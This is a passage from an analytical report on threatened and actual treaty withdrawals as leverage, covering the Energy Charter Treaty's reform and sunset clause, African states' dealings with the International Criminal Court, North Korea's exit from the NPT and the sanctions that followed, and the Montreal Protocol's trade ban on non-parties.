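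Tropper's calculation is correct for old fossil fuel investments from outside the EU, which are the main problem left for the states that withdrew. But his comparison assumes that those states would have applied the reform provisionally if they had stayed. Eleven of the forty remaining parties refused to do so. Seven of the eleven were EU members, not counting Lithuania, which was about to leave. If Germany had stayed but opted out of provisional application, it would be no better protected against claims over old investments than Belgium is now.

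Schaugg's advice to reform first is harder to rebut. He notes that adopting the reform did not prevent anyone from leaving afterwards. Governments that thought the reform inadequate could have let it pass in 2022 and still given notice of withdrawal, which would at least have given the states that stayed a better treaty sooner.

The withdrawals appear to have delayed the reform, although Steptoe suggests they may have accelerated it. The parties agreed on a text in June 2022 but took another 29 months to adopt it. The withdrawals did not lead to stricter climate terms either, since the main changes were still those of 2022.

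Still, the governments that wanted to leave used the blockade to make other EU members accept the EU's own exit before the reform could go to a vote. They won this concession through their control over the EU's votes, which they would have had even if none of them had left the treaty.

### The agreement to switch off claims within the EU

About 70% of the cases under the treaty were intra-EU disputes, in which an investor from one member state sued another member state. EU governments could try to rule these out without the consent of Japan or Türkiye through an inter se agreement, which reformers have also proposed for cannabis.

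The EU's Court of Justice had already held in *Komstroy*, in September 2021, that Article 26 does not apply to intra-EU disputes. Most tribunals hearing such cases refused to give up jurisdiction. On 26 June 2024 the EU and every member except Hungary declared that they shared the Court's view. On 18 February 2026 they signed a treaty that states the same position.

The European Parliament and Council's *Decision (EU) 2025/1904* (2025) contains the full text of the agreement, which states that Article 26 "cannot and never could serve as a legal basis" for intra-EU arbitration and that the sunset clause therefore never extended to it. Sweden ratified the agreement on 19 March 2026 and Germany on 26 May, providing the two ratifications needed for it to enter into force on 25 June. France and Bulgaria have since ratified it, according to *Agreement on the interpretation and application of the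 Energy Charter Treaty* (2026) in the Dutch government's Treaty Database.

The signatories wrote "never could" because they present the agreement as an interpretation of the old treaty. An agreement that changed the rules would normally affect only future claims, but the signatories want tribunals to drop pending cases too.

Veronika Korom and Szabolcs Nagy rejected this reasoning when the governments first used it in the 2024 declaration. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's summary, they argued that all the treaty's parties would have to join in such an interpretation, and that interpreting a provision cannot eliminate it. They also thought the declaration would fail as an inter se change, one made between only some of the parties, because it could harm the rights of non-EU parties. The preamble to the 2026 agreement addresses this last point by saying that the agreement concerns only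 relations between its signatories. In a separate declaration, Hungary supported ending future intra-EU claims but did not dispute the treaty's application to pending ones.

Decisions from early 2026 gave the EU little encouragement. Singapore's international commercial court upheld a £183 million award against Poland and found that Article 26 does apply within the EU. It relied on another article of the treaty, under which the rule more favourable to the investor prevails when two treaties conflict.

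On the day EU governments signed their agreement, a review committee refused to annul the solar ruling against Romania. The refusal gave investors weaker support than a new ruling on the legal question would have, because the committee considered only whether the tribunal had obviously exceeded its powers.

Both decisions came before the agreement entered into force, so they do not settle how tribunals will treat it. Even an investor who wins may have trouble collecting, since EU law treats these awards as unenforceable. Mondaq's *Intra-EU Energy Arbitration After Komstroy* suggests that companies may turn to contracts, national courts and insurance instead. Some investors who already hold awards are trying to enforce them outside the EU, in countries where the losing states own assets.

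None of this affects the Turkish company in the example, because Türkiye did not sign. In August 2024 IISD published a model agreement that EU and non-EU parties could use to delete the sunset clause between themselves. To sign it, non-EU governments would have to give up protection for their own companies, and the states that withdrew have little left to offer them inside the treaty. In May 2026 CAN Europe was still urging governments to neutralise the clause.

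### The withdrawals so far

The table's dates come from the Dutch government's Treaty Database and the Energy Charter Secretariat, except for the British notice, which Kluwer Arbitration Blog reported. For each party, the sunset clause runs for 20 years from the date in the last column.

| Party | Notice | Exit takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | December 2014 | January 2016 |
| France, Germany, Poland | December 2022 | December 2023 |
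| Luxembourg | June 2023 | June 2024 |
| Slovenia | October 2023 | October 2024 |
| Portugal | February 2024 | February 2025 |
| Spain | April 2024 | April 2025 |
| United Kingdom | 2024 | 2025 |
| Netherlands, EU, Euratom | June 2024 | June 2025 |
| Denmark | September 2024 | September 2025 |
| Lithuania | August 2025 | August 2026 |
| Iceland | March 2026 | March 2027 |
| Ireland | April 2026 | April 2027 |
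| Romania | May 2026 | May 2027 |
| Bulgaria | August 2026 | August 2027 |
| Moldova | September 2026 | September 2027 |
| Sweden | October 2026 | October 2027 |

Latvia's parliament approved withdrawal on 15 October 2026, and Finland's government asked its parliament to do the same on 5 November.

Pressure from the European Commission explains much of the latest wave of withdrawals. On 30 January 2026 the Commission began infringement proceedings against the sixteen EU members still in the treaty, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission calls on 16 Member States to withdraw* (2026). The Commission argued that the treaty falls within the EU's exclusive powers, so members may not stay in it without the EU. Climate policy still mattered to some governments. Romania called the treaty's protection of fossil fuels increasingly outdated, and Iceland, which is outside the EU, cited its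 climate goals. Ireland announced its exit in 2024 but took two years to give notice.

Leaving the treaty may bring Finland less relief than its government might hope. According to Hannes Snellman's *Finland Proposes Withdrawal From The Energy Charter Treaty* (2026), Finland has separate investment treaties with most of the non-EU parties, which offer investors largely the same protection.

The exits have also left the reform's future uncertain. Only Slovakia and Croatia had ratified the reform by late November 2026, although the Commission had told both to leave the treaty. Subtracting Lithuania from Steptoe's list leaves 39 parties, so the reform needs 30 ratifications. Once the six states that gave notice in 2026 have left, it will need 25 out of 33. Hannes Snellman counts 41 parties and seven notices, which would raise both thresholds slightly. Each departure can lower the threshold,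 but it also removes a state that might have ratified.

Latvia considered staying in the reformed treaty, but its climate and energy ministry dropped the idea partly because it could not tell when, or whether, enough states would ratify, according to bb.lv's *Латвия выходит из договора, который защищал энергетических инвесторов* (2026). The ministry also cited the difficulty of running the treaty after so many exits. In 2025 the parties struggled for a long time to assemble a quorum even to approve the organisation's senior officials.

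## African states and the International Criminal Court: a threatened mass withdrawal

Most governments that gave notice under the Energy Charter Treaty withdrew. African members of the International Criminal Court (ICC) talked about a joint exit for years, but only Burundi has left so far. Many of these members wanted the court to stop prosecuting serving presidents. In 2013 they won a smaller change, to the rules on when defendants must attend their trials.

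The ICC sits in The Hague and tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression when national courts are unwilling or unable to. Its founding treaty is the Rome Statute of 1998.

### Presidents as defendants

Under Article 27 of the Statute, no official position, including head of state, protects a person from prosecution. The court can act when a crime takes place on a member's territory or the suspect is a member's national. The UN Security Council can also refer a situation in a country that never joined to the court. It referred Darfur, a region of Sudan, in 2005, and in 2009 the court issued an arrest warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir.

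Kenya was a member of the court. The prosecutor charged Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto with crimes against humanity over the violence that killed more than 1,000 people after the 2007 election. In March 2013 Kenyans elected them president and deputy president.

The African Union (AU), the continent's main political organisation, wanted the Security Council to defer both the Sudanese and the Kenyan cases. Article 16 of the Statute lets the Council suspend a case for twelve months at a time. The AU also wanted immunity for sitting leaders, and Kenya proposed an amendment to Article 27 that would have provided it.

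Kenya's National Assembly voted in September 2013 to leave the court, although the government never gave notice. African leaders held a special summit in October, with a mass withdrawal under discussion, but did not call for one. They declared that no international court should try a serving African head of state, and that Kenyatta should not appear until the Security Council had answered their request.

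### What the threat of 2013 obtained

The Council voted on the Kenyan deferral on 15 November 2013. Seven members supported it and eight abstained, which left it two votes short.

Twelve days later the court's members changed its procedure instead. At their yearly meeting, the Assembly of States Parties, they adopted three new rules by consensus (ICC Assembly of States Parties, *Amendement au Règlement de procédure et de preuve*, 2013). According to the American Society of International Law, one rule concerned attendance by video and another allowed judges to excuse a defendant from parts of a trial. The third, rule 134 quater, let defendants with "extraordinary public duties at the highest national level" ask to miss the whole trial and have their lawyers represent them.

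The rule fitted Ruto's situation closely. His trial had opened in September, and the trial judges had already excused him from most hearings, but in October the appeals judges decided that the excusal was too generous. In January 2014 the trial judges used the new rule to excuse him again from all but certain hearings.

It helped others much less. It covered only defendants who had received a summons, which excluded al-Bashir because he was wanted under an arrest warrant. Kenyatta's trial never began. When he asked to miss a preparatory hearing in October 2014, the judges refused, and he handed his powers to Ruto for the trip to The Hague. The prosecutor dropped the charges that December, blaming a lack of cooperation by Kenya's government. The judges ended Ruto's case in 2016.

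It is hard to say how much the exit threat contributed to this change. The change came less than seven weeks after the summit, and it is difficult to imagine the Assembly writing such a rule for two ordinary defendants. But the members also had a practical reason to be flexible, because both Kenyans were still cooperating with the summonses and the court had no police to arrest them if they stopped. The trial judges had also already wanted to excuse Ruto before the summit.

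In January 2014, the African Union welcomed the new rules and noted that the proposals to amend the Statute itself would stay with a working group. Their prospects there looked poor. Shortly before the 2013 meeting, the ICC Assembly of States Parties had reported that several sponsors of earlier amendments had no news of them and that no delegation had asked for a discussion. Article 27 of the Statute has never been amended.

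### Why the rules could change and the Statute could not

If members cannot agree by consensus, changing the court's rules or amending the Statute requires the votes of two-thirds of all members. In 2013 the court had 122 members, so either change would have required 82 votes. The 34 African members would have needed 48 more votes from other regions.

A new rule applies as soon as the Assembly adopts it, but an amendment to Article 27 takes effect only when seven-eighths of the members have ratified it. In 2013 that meant 107 states, most of which would have had to ratify through their parliaments. Sixteen states could have blocked the amendment by not ratifying it. In Bolivia's case, by contrast, states that stayed silent were counted as consenting, which helped Bolivia.

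The African members could have used the same threshold to block any amendment to Article 27 that they disliked, but they would have lost that veto by leaving. The Statute also has an unusual safeguard for states in the minority, which lets a member leave immediately, without the usual year's notice, if an amendment of this kind enters into force against its wishes. This resembles the protection for outvoted members that Daßler and colleagues describe, but it does not help states that want an amendment and cannot get one.

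Attendance at trial was also much easier to compromise on than immunity for a serving president. A defendant can attend all of a trial, attend only the opening and the verdict, or follow it by video, so the members had intermediate options, as they did with postal rates. The members also could not have granted immunity through the rules, because under Article 51 the Statute prevails wherever the two conflict. Critics thought that rule 134 quater already came close to a conflict, since Article 27 requires equal treatment regardless of office.

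### Three notices and a strategy

South Africa, Burundi and the Gambia gave notice of withdrawal from the court in October and November 2016. South Africa had let al-Bashir leave the country after an AU summit in Johannesburg in 2015, despite its duty to arrest him. IBTimes UK's *ICC mass withdrawal plan could mean a new dawn for African institutions* traces South Africa's withdrawal to the criticism that followed. The prosecutor was examining Burundi's government over killings and torture during the unrest of 2015. The Gambia's president, Yahya Jammeh, ran one of the more repressive governments in West Africa, and his information minister accused the court of persecuting Africans.

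The AU took up the idea at its summit in January 2017. JURIST's *African Union leaders back leaving ICC* (2017) reported that a document Reuters saw before the summit proposed a coordinated withdrawal unless the court was reformed. It also noted that almost a third of the court's members were African. The proposal closely resembled the plan Bewley-Taylor had outlined for the drug treaties, but it had an existing organisation behind it, which the cannabis reformers have never had.

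The summit adopted an "ICC withdrawal strategy". Human Rights Watch's *AU's 'ICC Withdrawal Strategy' Less than Meets the Eye* (2017) explained that the decision only welcomed the three withdrawals and called on states to consider the strategy's recommendations. The strategy set no date for leaving and treated collective withdrawal as a subject for further research, although several news agencies reported that Africa was leaving. ISS's *The AU’s (other) ICC strategy* describes two strands, one of legal and institutional measures and the other political. A draft also recommended strengthening African courts to make the continent less dependent on the ICC.

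One commentator quoted in the Coalition for the ICC's *AU Summit 2017* thought the document read like a mostly reasonable list of possible reforms. The Togolese lawyer Désiré Assogbavi, also quoted there, suggested that the AU might be using the phrase "collective withdrawal" to put political pressure on the court. If so, it was a weak threat, because the court's other members could read in the same document that no state had committed to leaving.

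### Why the bloc did not hold

The divisions were public from the start. Nigeria, Senegal and Cape Verde entered formal reservations to the summit's decision, and Liberia entered one to the paragraph adopting the strategy. Malawi, Tanzania, Tunisia and Zambia asked for more time to study the strategy. The Associated Press' *African Leaders OK Strategy for Mass Withdrawal From ICC* (2017) cites a source close to the AU's legal council, who said that governments were split over whether to leave individually or together, although most wanted to amend the Statute's provisions on immunity.

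African governments had different experiences of the court. Uganda, the Democratic Republic of Congo, the Central African Republic and Mali had all asked it to investigate conflicts on their own territory, where its most likely targets included rebels fighting the government. The court could therefore help their presidents. The AU also included about twenty states that had never joined the Statute, among them Sudan, Ethiopia and Rwanda. These states could support a withdrawal strategy without having to leave the court themselves, so agreement at a summit was weak evidence of what the court's 34 African members would do.

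Assogbavi also argued that international law does not provide for collective withdrawal. Each state must send its own notice, and its own courts and voters can still object. In South Africa, the opposition Democratic Alliance challenged the government's notice. In February 2017 the High Court in Pretoria ruled that sending it without parliament's approval was unconstitutional, and the government revoked it on 7 March. A later withdrawal bill never passed.

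The Gambia decided to stay because it had a new president. Jammeh lost the December 2016 election to Adama Barrow, who had promised to return to international institutions, and the new government cancelled the withdrawal on 10 February. About five weeks after the AU adopted its strategy, two of the three states it had congratulated on leaving were staying, and neither had obtained anything from the other members in return.

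Because the state could revoke its notice of withdrawal, domestic opponents had a year to reverse the exit. A coalition whose members leave on separate dates and under separate constitutions faces this risk in every member state.

Burundi had no such check. The government that the prosecutor was examining stayed in power, and its withdrawal took effect on 27 October 2017.

### What the other members stood to lose

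When the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, every other member risked losing mail service to a huge market. A state's withdrawal from the ICC has much less effect on the other members. The court loses a small contribution to its budget and its automatic jurisdiction over future crimes committed in that country, but Germany and Japan are no less protected because Burundi left. The Security Council can also still refer a situation in a non-party to the court, as it did with Sudan, so even a complete African exit would not have ended the case against al-Bashir.

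A complete exit would still have badly damaged the court. At the beginning of 2017, nine of its ten investigations concerned African countries, and a court meant for the whole world would have lost more than a quarter of its members. The African states may therefore have had a critical mass in theory, but three departures fell far short of it. The court had 124 members when the withdrawal notices arrived in 2016 and has 125 now, because Kiribati, Armenia and Ukraine joined while Burundi and the Philippines left.

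### Jurisdiction after exit

Leaving also brought the departing governments less relief than they had hoped. Under Article 127, a withdrawal takes effect after one year. As is usual with treaties, duties from the period of membership survive, and the court can also continue with any matter already "under consideration". These provisions are narrower than the Energy Charter Treaty's sunset clause because they do not cover crimes committed after the withdrawal takes effect.

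In Burundi's case, the judges narrowly avoided a dispute about what the phrase covers. They authorised a full investigation on 25 October 2017, two days before the withdrawal took effect, into crimes committed up to the last day of Burundi's membership.

The Philippines' withdrawal was a much harder test of the provision. In February 2018 the prosecutor opened a preliminary examination, the inquiry that comes before a full investigation, into killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's "war on drugs". Duterte gave notice of withdrawal the following month, and the country left on 17 March 2019. The judges did not authorise a full investigation until September 2021. His lawyers later argued that a preliminary examination was not enough to preserve the court's jurisdiction, so the court had acted two and a half years too late.

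The Appeals Chamber rejected this on 22 April 2026. The Daily Tribune's *'FINAL': ICC Appeals Chamber ends Duterte's camp jurisdiction challenge* (2026) reports that the judges dismissed all four grounds of appeal by four votes to one. Gajitos's *Why ICC still has jurisdiction over Duterte despite Philippines’ exit* quotes the court's explanation that a state should not be able to escape its responsibilities by giving notice once it learns the prosecutor is looking at it. The court can therefore try crimes committed in the Philippines from 1 November 2011, when the country joined, to 16 March 2019.

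The judgment makes withdrawal far less useful to a leader who fears prosecution, because the prosecutor only has to begin a preliminary examination before the withdrawal takes effect. But the court still depends on governments to make arrests. Its investigation of Burundi has not yet led to a trial. Duterte reached The Hague in March 2025 because his successor's government handed him over, and his trial opened on 30 November 2026.

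### The exits since 2025

Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, three neighbours under military rule, announced together in September 2025 that they were leaving the court. They called it "a tool of neocolonial repression", according to The Straits Times' *ICC confirms Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger move to leave court* (2026). They waited nine months before sending the letters that start the one-year notice period. Niger notified the UN on 18 June 2026 and the other two on 24 June, according to Human Rights Watch's *Sahel Countries’ Withdrawal From ICC Betrays Victims* (2026), so they remain members until June 2027.

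This is a small-scale version of the joint exit that the AU never managed. The three governments have similar interests, since human rights groups accuse each country's armed forces of mass killings and none of the governments has to win an election soon. They do not appear to have asked for an amendment as a condition of staying. The Assembly's leadership expressed regret and invited them to talk, and the terms did not change.

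Withdrawal may not give Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger much protection for past conduct either. The court has been investigating Mali since 2013, and Amnesty International's *Burkina Faso/Mali/Niger* (2026) points out that Mali's withdrawal does not affect that investigation. Amnesty knew of no public investigation in Burkina Faso or Niger. If the reasoning in the Duterte judgment holds, the prosecutor has until those two countries' exits take effect to open a preliminary examination there.

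Viktor Orbán announced Hungary's withdrawal in April 2025, during a visit by the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, whom the court wanted to arrest. Hungary was due to leave on 2 June 2026, but voters replaced Orbán's government during the notice period, as had happened in the Gambia. His successor, Péter Magyar, stopped the withdrawal before it took effect, according to The Brussels Times' *Prime Minister Magyar stops Hungary's withdrawal from the ICC*. Hungary remained a member on the same terms.

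Most of the later departures followed an American campaign. In July 2026 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said he would press members to leave. *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (Quell, 2026) reported that Chad's foreign minister openly said an American official had asked his country to reconsider its membership. Venezuela, Nauru and Tajikistan also gave notice. The court was investigating Venezuela and had criticised Tajikistan for not arresting the Russian president, Vladimir Putin. By late November seven of the 125 members were withdrawing, according to Reuters' *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026). Four of the seven are African, and their departure would leave 29 African members.

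The African demand of 2013 has returned, this time backed by a non-party, the United States. On 9 October 2026 it imposed sanctions on the whole court but allowed certain dealings with it to continue for six months. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) calls this an ultimatum to the court's members, to whom Washington had presented the delay as time to negotiate a solution. The United States wants the court to have jurisdiction only over nationals of its members. Arab News' *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* reports that, as the Assembly met on 30 November, diplomats said nobody had made a concrete proposal to amend the Statute, but some thought members could "clarify" the court's jurisdiction over serving leaders of non-parties.

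The United States never joined the court, so it cannot threaten to withdraw. It exerts pressure through sanctions that threaten the court's access to the banks, software and dollars it needs to operate. This pressure has revived discussion of immunity for heads of state, which seven notices of withdrawal had not done. The Statute is as hard to amend now as it was for Kenya. Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* (2026) cites a JusticeInfo estimate that a vote on an amendment could come in December 2027 at the earliest. Ratification would follow. The sanctions are due to take full effect in April. Members who want to offer the United States a concession by then would have to change the court's rules, as they did in 2013, and Article 27 would still limit those changes.

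## Enforcement against states outside a treaty: North Korea and the Montreal Protocol

Just as the United States is using sanctions against a court it never joined, members of a treaty can put pressure on states outside it. If they can make being outside the treaty bad enough, a threat to leave loses most of its force. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets a party leave on three months' notice, and the UN imposed sanctions on North Korea only after it had left and tested a bomb. Parties to the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, by contrast agreed in advance to stop trading in those chemicals with non-parties.

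### The NPT's exit clause

The NPT recognises five states as nuclear powers, and all its other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. They also accept safeguards, a system of inspections and accounting run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

Article X of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and say what those events are.

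Much of this wording came from the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. The NPT's drafters added the requirements to notify the Security Council and to state reasons. Nielsen and Simpson (2004), in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*, conclude that the Council may review a state's reasons but not veto its exit. Bunn and Rhinelander, in *NPT Withdrawal*, argue that the Council can forbid an exit or attach conditions to it if the exit threatens international peace. They rely partly on the Council's general powers under the UN Charter, which don't depend on Article X. But each of the Council's five permanent members can veto the use of those powers.

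### A notice suspended with one day left

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement did not enter into force until April 1992. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, inspectors soon found that the plutonium it had declared did not match their analysis of its nuclear waste. This suggested that it had more than it had admitted. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. It blamed a joint American and South Korean military exercise and the inspection demand, which it said relied on fabricated American intelligence.

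On 11 May the Security Council called on North Korea to comply, with China and Pakistan abstaining. According to Bunn and Rhinelander, most members seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty, but China's opposition reduced the resolution to a request.

The United States then negotiated with North Korea directly. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, the two governments issued a joint statement, which PA-X's *Joint Statement of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (1993) reproduces. North Korea suspended its withdrawal for "as long as it considers necessary". The two sides agreed on principles that included assurances against the threat or use of force, and promised to keep talking. The Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Halts Pullout From Nuclear Treaty* (1993) reported that North Korea had bowed to American pressure, but North Korea had also obtained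 direct talks with Washington.

The larger concessions came sixteen months later. In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon so quickly that inspectors could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history. It left the IAEA in June. Bunn and Rhinelander write that the United States was preparing to attack the site when former president Jimmy Carter met the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, and reported that Kim was willing to negotiate.

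The result was the Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994. North Korea promised to freeze its reactors and plutonium plant and eventually dismantle them. In return, the United States would arrange for two modern reactors with a combined capacity of about 2,000 megawatts, of a type less suited to making plutonium for bombs. It would also supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year, according to KEDO, the consortium created to build the reactors.

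North Korea had therefore won compensation outside the treaty, whose text did not change. It does not seem to have wanted an amendment, which would have needed the approval of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear powers and every party on the IAEA's board. It needed no coalition because other governments feared what it might do outside the treaty. Bolivia, by contrast, had promised to keep controlling drugs while it was outside the drug treaty. It is hard to say how much the withdrawal notice helped North Korea, though. The unloaded fuel contained plutonium that North Korea could extract for weapons, which would have alarmed Washington even if North Korea had never mentioned Article X.

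### The exit of 2003

The freeze lasted about eight years. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had acknowledged a secret programme to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb. KEDO stopped the oil deliveries. North Korea then lifted the freeze, cut the IAEA's seals and expelled its inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day. It argued that it had suspended its 1993 notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, so it needed to give only one more day's notice.

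The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect but does not mention suspending one. If the 1993 statement amounted to a revocation, North Korea had to give a new three months' notice, but if a state can suspend a notice, one day was enough. North Korea had laid the basis for this argument in a letter to the United Nations (1994), which claimed that its safeguards agreement had been "as good as suspended" since 12 June 1993.

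Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, read the three-month notice period as a promise rather than a condition of leaving. If he is right, North Korea may owe reparation to any state harmed by the short notice, but its exit could still be valid. He also considered that the exit might have taken effect only after the three months had passed. Du Preez and Potter (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*, adopted that later date, 10 April 2003.

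The other parties have never settled whether North Korea is still a party to the treaty. According to the IAEA, neither they, the three depositary governments nor the Security Council issued an agreed statement on the withdrawal. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026) still counted 191 parties in May 2026, a total that includes North Korea. That month North Korea's UN envoy said his country was not bound by the treaty, Euronews reported. Russia tried to remove a passage on North Korea's weapons from the conference's draft final document, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The conference adopted no document, mainly because of a dispute over Iran.

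Leaving North Korea's status under the NPT open lets other governments keep saying that the country has duties under the treaty. But it also means there is no clear rule for the next state that withdraws. In 2004 Germany proposed barring states that violate the NPT from leaving it. France wanted any state that left to return the nuclear materials and equipment it had received from other countries while a member.

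Bunn and Rhinelander supported tougher rules but doubted that North Korea would have had much to return. Its reactor was based on a British design that was already public, and the uranium probably came from its own mines. In 2009 the Security Council promised in Resolution 1887 to address without delay any notice of withdrawal from the NPT.

### What set off the sanctions

The IAEA referred North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003. In April the Council expressed concern but imposed no penalty for the withdrawal. China had again opposed stronger action, according to Bunn and Rhinelander, and instead hosted talks among six governments. At those talks in September 2005, North Korea, still outside the treaty, agreed to give up its nuclear programme in exchange for economic aid and security guarantees.

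North Korea carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006. Five days later the UN Security Council unanimously imposed sanctions that banned sales of nuclear technology, heavy weapons and luxury goods to North Korea and allowed states to inspect cargo, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Nuclear Test by Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2006). In the same decision, *Resolution 1718 (2006)* (2006), the Council demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal from the treaty, which it had left about three years and nine months earlier. The Council acted because of the test, but it also treated the withdrawal as part of the problem.

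The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of eleven governments, lists ten UN Security Council resolutions imposing sanctions on North Korea between 2006 and 2017. The harshest came in 2016 and 2017, when the Council restricted and then banned the country's main exports, including coal, seafood and textiles, and limited its oil imports.

These measures did serious economic damage. South Korea's central bank estimates that North Korean exports fell from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to $240 million in 2018, a drop of more than 90%. It also estimates that the economy shrank by 3.5% in 2017 and 4.1% in 2018. North Korea publishes few statistics, so these figures are uncertain. Later losses are harder to attribute to sanctions because the government closed the country's borders during the pandemic.

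North Korea found other sources of money. Its hackers stole at least $1.65 billion between January and September 2025, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*, which summarises a report by the monitoring team. The American government put the 2025 total at more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). That is close to the $2.6 billion a year in exports it had lost by 2018, though North Korea cannot turn everything it steals into usable money.

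North Korea also sells weapons. The monitoring team reported in May 2025 that the country had sent Russia at least 100 ballistic missiles, nine million shells and rockets, and more than 11,000 troops, according to Euromaidan Press' *North Korea’s troops, shells, missiles aided Russia in war against Ukraine*. North Korea received fuel and weapons in return.

North Korea has carried out six nuclear tests, and its programme has continued to grow. In August 2026 the IAEA reported a new enrichment plant at Yongbyon with room for up to 28 cascades, the linked groups of centrifuges that enrich uranium, according to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* reported that another plant, at Kangson, appears to have begun operating in a new annex in January. On 20 August 2026 President Trump put the arsenal at 57 warheads,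 according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, August 26, 2026* (2026).

Sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. They may have slowed it, but nobody can observe how fast it would have grown without them. They also came late, as North Korea already had a bomb when the first sanctions began and had carried out five nuclear tests before the Security Council banned all its coal exports.

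### Three groups of willing states

UN sanctions bind every UN member. Groups of willing states also enforce nuclear rules through their own laws and police powers. The United States does something similar on its own when it certifies other countries' drug policies.

One of these groups, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, tries to prevent dangerous exports. The NPT already forbids its parties to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to non-nuclear states unless safeguards cover the material. But in 1974 India, which had never joined the treaty, tested a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the group, which now has 48 members. They agree by consensus on lists of sensitive goods, and each applies the lists through its own export licences. Since 1992 they have generally required a non-nuclear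 buyer to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, not just on the goods it is buying.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group cannot control sellers outside it, such as the smuggling network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, which supplied North Korea with centrifuge technology. Its members can also make exceptions. In 2008 they exempted India from the rule requiring safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, partly because the United States wanted closer relations with India. India obtained access to foreign reactors and fuel without joining the NPT or giving up its weapons. A state important enough to the suppliers could therefore stay outside the treaty and still get much of what treaty members get.

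In December 2002 Spanish sailors boarded a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen, but the United States let the cargo continue because no law prohibited the sale. President George W. Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative five months later. More than a hundred governments now support it and promise to use their existing legal powers to stop shipments related to weapons of mass destruction.

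The initiative has no treaty or permanent staff, and it gives its members no new right to board a foreign ship on the high seas. Members normally need permission from the state where the ship is registered. The United States has made permission easier to get through boarding agreements with countries that have large shipping registers, such as Panama and Liberia. China has not joined, which matters because most of North Korea's trade is with China. Outsiders cannot easily judge the results, since governments keep many interceptions secret.

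The newest group is the monitoring team whose reports describe the thefts and arms sales. A UN panel of eight experts had done this work since 2009, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. The Security Council had to renew the panel's mandate regularly, and in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal. Lederer reported in *Russian veto effectively ends the UN panel that monitors North Korea* that Western governments accused Russia of trying to hide its own purchases of North Korean weapons. The panel closed on 30 April.

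Russia could end the panel by itself because the panel would expire unless the Council voted to keep it. The sanctions have no expiry date, so Russia would need a new resolution to lift them, and other permanent members could veto that.

In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries formed the monitoring team to replace the panel. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) describes it as a voluntary collective. It can publish evidence, but it has no Chinese or Russian members, and no government has to answer it. The UN committee that oversees the sanctions still exists, but at the start of May 2026 it had no chair for that year, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

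All three groups work only to the extent that important neighbours and suppliers cooperate. In September 2026 the European Union insisted in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 6* (2026) that UN sanctions remained in force, but complained that Russian officials were calling North Korea's disarmament a "closed issue".

### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 included provisions on states that did not join. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Every country benefits when others stop using CFCs, even if it keeps using them itself.

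Negotiators feared that a small group of countries would cut their use of ozone-depleting chemicals while factories moved elsewhere. They therefore agreed that the Protocol would enter into force only once at least eleven states had ratified it and its parties accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. It met both conditions in time to take effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date its terms allowed.

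From 1990, parties had to ban imports of CFCs from non-parties. A later amendment banned exports to non-parties, starting in 1993. The Protocol also covered products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. The researcher Duncan Brack explains that parties had three years to list these products, and that those that did not object to the list then had one year to ban imports of them from non-parties. A non-party could avoid the restrictions by submitting data showing that it met the Protocol's limits.

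Brack found that negotiators later disagreed about the main purpose of the ban. Some wanted it to bring in as many states as possible. Others wanted to keep the industry from moving to countries without limits, and regarded wider membership as a side effect.

The threat of losing export markets did not persuade China and India. Both had large home markets and expected to need many more refrigerators, so they could plan to make CFCs for their own people. They refused to join without help to pay for substitutes. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, paid for by richer countries. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also had ten extra years to meet the limits.

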